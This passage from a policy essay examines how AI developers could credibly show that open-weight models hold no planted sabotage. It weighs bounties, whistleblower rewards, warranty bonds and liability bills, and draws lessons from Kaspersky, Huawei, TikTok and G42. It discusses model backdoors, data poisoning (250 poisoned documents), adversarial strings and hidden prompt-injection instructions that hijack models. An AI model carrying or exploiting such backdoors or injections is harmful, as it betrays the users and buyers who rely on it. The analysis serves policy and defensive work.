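A developer could make sabotage more likely to be detected by offering a reward to anyone who finds a backdoor. But a reward for finding something that probably isn't there attracts little effort. Suppose a skilled team thinks there is a 2% chance that the model contains sabotage and a 10% chance that the team would find it if it were there. A $10 million reward then has an expected value of $20,000 to the team, enough for perhaps a few days' work. An unclaimed reward may therefore only mean that nobody looked very hard. Paying several teams for documented searches, whatever they find, would give buyers better evidence.

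Rewards also attract mistaken claims. If 1,000 people submit claims and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Repeating the test with new prompts would eliminate nearly all of these lucky passes, but not claims based on odd behavior that is real but has an innocent cause.

Persuading employees to report sabotage may be easier than finding it by searching a model. With a penalty of 1,000, a saboteur would be deterred if five people knew about the sabotage and each had a 4.4% chance of revealing it. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims that an AI project is harmless, such as when a developer deceives outside auditors by choosing which model to show them. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission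 as a precedent, which pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large fraud cases. Ideally, the risk of exposure would prevent most misconduct, and the program would rarely have to pay.

Brundage warns that such payments could encourage people to leak trade secrets, or to cause the misconduct they report. An engineer could add 250 poisoned documents and have a friend claim the reward. A Chinese company can release its staff from their confidentiality agreements and let a foreign trustee pay whistleblowers, but it can't stop its government from prosecuting them for revealing state secrets. Its offer is therefore more convincing as protection against rogue employees or managers than against sabotage ordered by the government.

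### What the bond would have to define

| Term | A possible rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited behavior | A specific condition makes the released file, identified by its hash, at least ten times as likely to cause a listed harm | Ordinary defects, and changes made by others after release |
| Standard of proof | The accuser reproduces the effect in new tests, and the developer must then show an innocent cause | Outsiders can't see the training records |
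| Judge | Each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and they meet in a neutral country | Neither side trusts the other's courts |
| Duration | Anyone can file a claim for five years after release | Backdoors can stay dormant |
| Payout | A fixed sum pays the finder first, then harmed users, and any remainder goes to public research | The holder might look for an excuse to keep the money |

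The tenfold rule would clear DeepSeek-R1 of the Tibet accusation, because the share of answers with vulnerabilities rose by less than half. But a saboteur who read the contract could design a backdoor that made harm nine times as likely. Researchers can also construct meaningless strings of characters that make almost any language model misbehave, so misbehavior on an unusual input can't be enough to forfeit $1 billion.

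For this reason the second stage of proof matters most. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan proposes a similar approach for negligence cases. If a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. In a bond dispute, an honest developer could defend itself by giving the arbitrators its post-training data and saved weights. An honest developer with poor records might lose, so developers should offer bonds only for models whose training they documented from the start.

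Arbitration has a practical advantage over consent to a foreign court. China and the United States both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions, whereas Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Taking penalties from money the developer already holds abroad would mostly avoid the need for enforcement in China.

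A saboteur could wait out a five-year limit. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill for US states addresses this by giving victims six years from the discovery of an injury to sue. A bond could not easily do the same, because no bank would guarantee $1 billion indefinitely at a predictable price.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot promise now

Current licenses do not commit developers to penalties if sabotage is found. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT License, which provides software "as is", without any warranty, and rules out liability for damages. Moonshot AI (2025) used the same disclaimer for Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's newer license for Kimi K3 extends the "as is" clause to the model's output, including any code it writes. The license does not name a court or provide a remedy.

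These disclaimers are not a sign of guilt, since Ai2 publishes nearly everything about Olmo 3's training and still uses a license with similar terms. A developer could leave its license unchanged and sign a separate warranty against planted backdoors.

The disclaimers also probably wouldn't protect a developer that committed sabotage, even in a Chinese court, because Article 506 of China's Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse a party from liability for property losses it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. But the user would still have to prove the sabotage, perhaps against a company that had acted on government orders.

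Large hosting companies are in the best position to ask for more. The Kimi K3 license requires any company that sells access to the model and has total revenue above $20 million in twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. A host could insist on a warranty and a bond in that agreement. Just Security warns that customers might never see the terms, so the host would have to publish the warranty to reassure them.

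### What the SAFE AI Act would change

On December 2, 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For example, if a company's AI agent broke into another firm's computers on its own, the victim could seek damages from the model's developer.

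That fits accidents better than sabotage. A developer that plants a backdoor intends the result, and the first victim is often the model's own user, who is not a third party. But a victim who can't tell sabotage from a malfunction might be able to sue over the malfunction. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because responsibility may fall on the developer, the cloud host or the business that built the agent, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

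The draft is a long way from becoming law. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The bill would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could therefore pass a law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, and would bar liability waivers.

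Two other federal proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would do this for third parties, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would let users sue developers over an express warranty, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This could make a written promise about backdoors easier to enforce.

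A law that applies to every developer raises the penalty for saboteurs, but obeying it doesn't distinguish an honest company from a dishonest one. Such a law may also have little effect on a Chinese developer that gives its weights away and owns almost nothing in the United States, since a victim who won in an American court might collect nothing. The developer could send a signal by voluntarily placing money where a successful claimant could collect it.

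## How governments received such signals from Kaspersky, Huawei, TikTok and G42

A signal may fail to persuade a government even if it would persuade a careful buyer. To reassure officials in Washington and London, Kaspersky, Huawei, TikTok and G42 opened their source code to inspection, moved their data, paid American supervisors or gave up Chinese partners. Officials distrusted all four companies largely because of a foreign government, though none of the companies was trying to prove that an AI model had no backdoor.

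### Kaspersky's transparency centers

Kaspersky is an antivirus software company founded in Moscow in 1997. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told most federal agencies to begin removing its software within 90 days, and Congress banned all federal use from October 2018. A department official gave three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help, and antivirus software has broad access to the machines it protects.

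Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. Fortune (2018) reported that the company promised to store customers' data in Switzerland, where an independent organization would supervise a log of everyone who viewed the data. In November 2018 Kaspersky opened a center in Zurich where approved visitors could examine its source code, updates and virus-detection rules. A Kaspersky vice-president estimated that the data centers and transparency centers would cost $12 million by the end of 2019, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Kaspersky finished moving American, Canadian and European users' data in November 2020, and its website now lists transparency centers in 13 cities.

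Visitors who inspected Kaspersky's code in Zurich could verify only what it looked like that day. Antivirus software constantly receives new detection rules, so a clean inspection is weak evidence about the next update. Visits were also rare, with B2B Cyber Security reporting just over 25 since 2018, mostly by corporate clients.

The company also sued over the federal ban and lost. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress did not have to wait for proof of harm. The judges considered both the "not insignificant probability" of a break-in and the damage it could do. They noted that everyone outside the federal government could still buy the software.

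That changed in 2024, after a Commerce Department review that began with a Justice Department referral in August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2024 Kaspersky made a much stronger offer, which its founder later described in *A shield of trust*. Kaspersky would give an outside reviewer the complete source code, its history, and a copy of the system that turns the code into finished software, so the reviewer could check that the software built from the code matched what customers received. The reviewer could also block any update it had not approved and signed.

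The US Commerce Department rejected Kaspersky's offer in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) banned new sales from July 20 and updates from September 29. Kaspersky had not disputed that it must comply with requests from Russia's security service, the FSB. The department concluded that changing the company's American staff and operations would do little to reduce the risk while employees in Russia could still access its technical systems.

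Even a perfect review of Kaspersky's code would not have resolved all of the Commerce Department's objections. The department feared that Russia might have Kaspersky withhold protection from chosen customers, and a reviewer who can stop a malicious update still can't make the company send a protective one. Kaspersky could also tell hackers which machines ran vulnerable software without changing its own code. The move to Switzerland did not help either, because the department cited the Swiss servers as one of the foreign connections that gave it authority over the company's sales.

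Kaspersky complained that Commerce had ignored its proposal and blamed the "present geopolitical climate" (Kaspersky, 2024). Commerce says it considered every proposed measure, but its detailed reply is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it considered them.

The ban did not cover Kaspersky's purely informational services, such as threat reports, training and consulting. Russian law also applies to the people who provide those services, but the services don't put Kaspersky software on customers' machines. Russia's legal power over the company therefore seems to have mattered mainly because Russia could use that power through the software.

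### Huawei's evaluation center in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, accepted much deeper inspection in Britain. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the center, but the roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products they examined. From 2014 a board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy, oversaw the work, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year.

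The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but phone networks run binaries, the machine-readable files that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To show that the code they had read was the code in use, the inspectors had to compile it themselves and get an equivalent binary. They tried this with four products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why they had not succeeded by the end of 2018:

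- The computers that built the software contained leftover code from earlier builds.
- Some of the compilers could produce different output from the same input.
- Components labeled as the same version differed significantly.

One Huawei product compiled repeatably, but no British operator could install that version. After eight years of inspections, the NCSC still could not be confident that British networks were running the inspected code.

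Huawei then made progress. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, the inspectors matched eight builds to their source code in 2019, but only as a special project rather than as a normal result of Huawei's process. Britain's four operators also ran five versions of the software for the same 5G base station between them, so the inspectors had to examine each one.

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This is only weak evidence of Huawei's honesty, because a saboteur could easily hide one deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones. The openness also harmed Huawei, since the British government described its poor engineering in detail in a public report every year. An honest but careless AI developer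 would take the same risk by letting auditors in.

Inspection did get faults fixed. Many circuit boards in British networks relied on an obsolete operating system. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of them by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% in 2020, according to the oversight board's *Annual Report 2021*. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to fix.

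In January 2020 the British government let operators keep using Huawei equipment in limited parts of their networks, on condition that the inspections continued. In July it told them to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and, by 2027, to remove what they had already installed. The United States had tightened its export rules in May to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some of those products.

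American sanctions had already made inspection harder. The United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on an export blacklist in 2019. The inspection center was part of that subsidiary, so it had trouble getting some testing tools until a new company took over the center in November 2020.

The official explanation for the July decision is plausible, but ministers were also under pressure from Washington and from members of their own party who wanted Huawei removed. Worse inspection results do not seem to explain the reversal, since the board recorded progress in 2020 on matching code to binaries and on fixing known faults, though it recorded no overall improvement in quality.

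The British government also had economic reasons to find a way of managing the risk from Huawei. In 2013 the company had promised to invest and spend £1.3 billion in Britain, and in 2015 it was on track to do so, according to the board's *Annual Report 2016*. British operators already relied on its equipment. Inspection may have helped the government justify a choice it wanted to make anyway.

### TikTok's Project Texas

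TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, spent far more than Kaspersky. The Justice Department (2024) argued that China could exploit the app, and officials worried about the data it collected on Americans and which videos it showed them. Project Texas, which began in March 2021, was meant to put both under American supervision. According to a timeline from TikTok, all new American traffic went through servers run by the Texas company Oracle by July 2022. In August, Oracle began reviewing the app's source code, and IAPP (2022), a privacy professionals' association, reported that Oracle was also vetting the software that recommends and removes videos.

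The plan also separated the people who ran the American service from ByteDance. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control access to American users' data. Lawfare explained that its directors would report to CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, instead of to ByteDance. Axios' *TikTok's Austin angle* (2024) put the cost at $1.5 billion.

Oracle could see where data went, but checking the code was harder. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines, according to Senator Markey's office. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, reading that much code once would take

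2,000,000,000 / (400 × 2,000) = 2,500 years.

A thousand reviewers would need two and a half years to check TikTok's code, and the company's engineers would have changed much of it by then. Automated tools can do much of the checking, but they might miss a small change in which political videos the app recommends.

TikTok carried out much of the plan before the government had agreed to it. The two sides had a draft agreement by August 2022 but never signed a final one. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it.

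In December 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law. It deferred to the government's view that Project Texas offered too little oversight and left TikTok too entangled with China, according to Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024). The court noted that officials had held "dozens of meetings" and considered "scores of drafts" of the safeguards (quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation). The judges did not test Oracle's controls, so the ruling is better evidence of how much courts defer on national security than of whether the controls worked.

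The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while he arranged a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American service's data security and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle again supervises security. When the White House proposed that role, critics called it a rerun of a flawed plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

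The sale differed from Project Texas mainly in changing who owns the company. But the president had also changed, and the new one wanted to keep the app running, so the change of control alone may not explain why the sale succeeded where supervision had failed. Four months after the sale, Senator Markey was still not reassured. He asked whether code review would catch malicious code that China had hidden in an urgent security patch, and his office objected that TikTok's American business still had operational ties to ByteDance.

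Some critics did not accept that security was the main issue. The Internet Governance Project called the pressure on TikTok trade protectionism, encouraged by lobbying from Meta, a TikTok competitor. If this view is right, evidence about the app would not have changed the outcome.

### G42's break with China

The United Arab Emirates is an American partner, but American officials feared that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would pass American technology to China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so G42 could not plausibly claim to be independent of its government.

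In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. The newspaper reported two months later that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese firms. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to follow security rules that the two companies had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke the rules. G42 thus accepted a penalty of a kind that another AI developer might offer, but the agreement was not public.

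Outsiders could also verify little of G42's break with China. They could learn that G42 had sold shares in Chinese companies, but not whether its engineers still talked to former partners. Microsoft could check more, since it had a seat on G42's board and G42 had agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the partnership's success, so it was not an ideal inspector.

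The US government extended its trust to G42 in stages. In late 2024 it approved exports of advanced chips to a data center in the Emirates that Microsoft would operate, and required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 itself buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

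G42's concessions probably helped, because they addressed officials' complaints. But the US government had other reasons to agree. It wanted Gulf states to build their AI industries on American rather than Chinese technology, and American companies wanted the sales. In March 2025 the Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Business ties to the president's family also make it harder to judge how much G42's signals influenced the US government. The New York Times reported that MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Two weeks later, the White House agreed to a large chip deal with the Emirates. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

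### What moved the decisions

| Company | Main official objection | How far the offer met it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Russia could order the company to misuse its software | Partly, since a reviewer could block a bad update but not an order | US sales ban |
| Huawei in Britain | Poor engineering, then redesigned products that might be too hard to inspect | Partly, until the supply of chips changed | About ten years of supervised use, then removal |
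| TikTok | China could use ByteDance to get data or shape what Americans see | Partly, since ByteDance still owned the app | Forced sale |
| G42 | American technology could reach China | Largely, if G42 kept its promises | Chip exports approved |

The amount a company spent does not explain how governments received its offer. TikTok's Project Texas cost about 125 times what Kaspersky reported spending on its first centers, and neither offer was accepted. This fits the theory that expense alone does not separate honest companies from dishonest ones.

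Inspection had its clearest effect in Britain, where Huawei had to accept it in order to stay. The United States treated the company much more harshly. A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it and equipment from ZTE, another Chinese company, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Huawei was subject to the same Chinese laws in both cases, so the difference came at least partly from the governments judging it.

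Moving data abroad did little to help Kaspersky or TikTok. The United States decided in favor of TikTok and G42 after changes in ownership and partners, but both companies had strong supporters in Washington too. Four cases can't establish a rule, particularly when each government was also weighing trade, alliances and domestic politics. They also leave out companies that reassured officials without making the news.

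### When evidence about the product doesn't answer the objection

British complaints about Huawei were mostly about quality. If inspectors find an obsolete operating system, the company can replace it and inspectors can check again. The US Commerce Department's main objection to Kaspersky was that Russia could give the company orders, and nothing about the software could change that.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a company has already sabotaged its product, and a 10% chance that within five years it will obey an order from its government to misuse the product. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. Perfect proof that the product is clean today would lower it only to 10%. An official who bans any product with a risk above 5% would still ban this one, even if they fully believed the proof.

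To get below 5%, the company would have to change who can give it orders or limit what it could do if it obeyed. Kaspersky tried to limit what it could do by offering to let a reviewer block its updates, but this did not cover withholding updates or passing information to hackers. Kaspersky had also argued in court that Congress could have let federal agencies keep using its products if it stopped operating in Russia. The judges replied that this would merely replace one burden with another, so the case left open whether leaving Russia would have satisfied the government.

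The separation condition assumed that buyers would trust a developer whose signal succeeded. If there is only a probability r that the government will respond by changing its decision, an honest developer gains by signaling only if

r × B > c.

If trust is worth $100 million and a signal costs $40 million, signaling is worthwhile only when r is above 40%. If r is 25%, an honest developer should expect to lose $15 million by signaling, so it will stay silent. The government may then treat that silence as suspicious, even though its own reluctance to respond caused it.

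A company can improve its odds by finding out what evidence the government would accept before it spends money on providing it. G42 negotiated its security rules with both governments involved, and export licenses followed. TikTok built most of Project Texas before learning that it was not enough. A government that wants honest companies to identify themselves could publish in advance what evidence it would accept and what it would permit in return.

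A signal that fails with one government may still be worth sending to customers in other countries. Kaspersky says its sales bookings grew 11% in 2023, six years after the first American ban. The company doesn't show that its transparency centers caused any of that growth, but customers outside the United States could take them into account.

### What differs for a fixed model

Most of what Commerce feared from Kaspersky required a continuing connection between the company and its customers. A buyer who downloads a model's weights and runs them on an isolated machine can cut that connection:

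| What Commerce feared from Kaspersky | Could a developer do it with a downloaded model? |
|---|---|
| Collect customers' data | No, if the operator blocks outside connections |
| Send a malicious update | No, unless the buyer installs a new version |
| Withhold an update | Yes, but the old model keeps working as before |
| Tell hackers about weaknesses | Yes, if hackers can get text in front of the model |
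| Build in a flaw during development | Yes |

An order given after release can't change the buyer's copy, so most of the 10% risk from future orders in the official's calculation would disappear for that copy. Evidence about the file would therefore matter much more than evidence about Kaspersky's software did.

The remaining risk from future government orders is that the developer might have to reveal its model's weaknesses, even years after release. Its engineers may know which hidden instructions in a web page or email would hijack the model. A buyer can reduce this risk by testing the model against such attacks and limiting what it can do without approval.

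Huawei's matching problem is also easier in one respect with model weights, because an American buyer can use a British inspector's results if the hashes of their copies match. Matching the weights to the training data is harder.

Officials may not accept that a downloaded model is different. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could use the Kaspersky ban as a precedent for banning named developers, such as Moonshot, over ties to Chinese security services. It also points to a January 2025 rule that bans a category of technology for internet-connected cars if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar ban on models would exclude even an honest developer, whatever evidence it offered.

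The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's equipment and drones from the Chinese company DJI, and argue that models are even harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them. That concern applies even to a clean model, because a buyer that builds its business around the model will eventually want the next version, and by then the developer may have received new orders from its government. An official worried about those orders could, without contradiction, approve one inspected file for use on isolated machines while refusing automatic updates, the developer's online service, and any uninspected later version.
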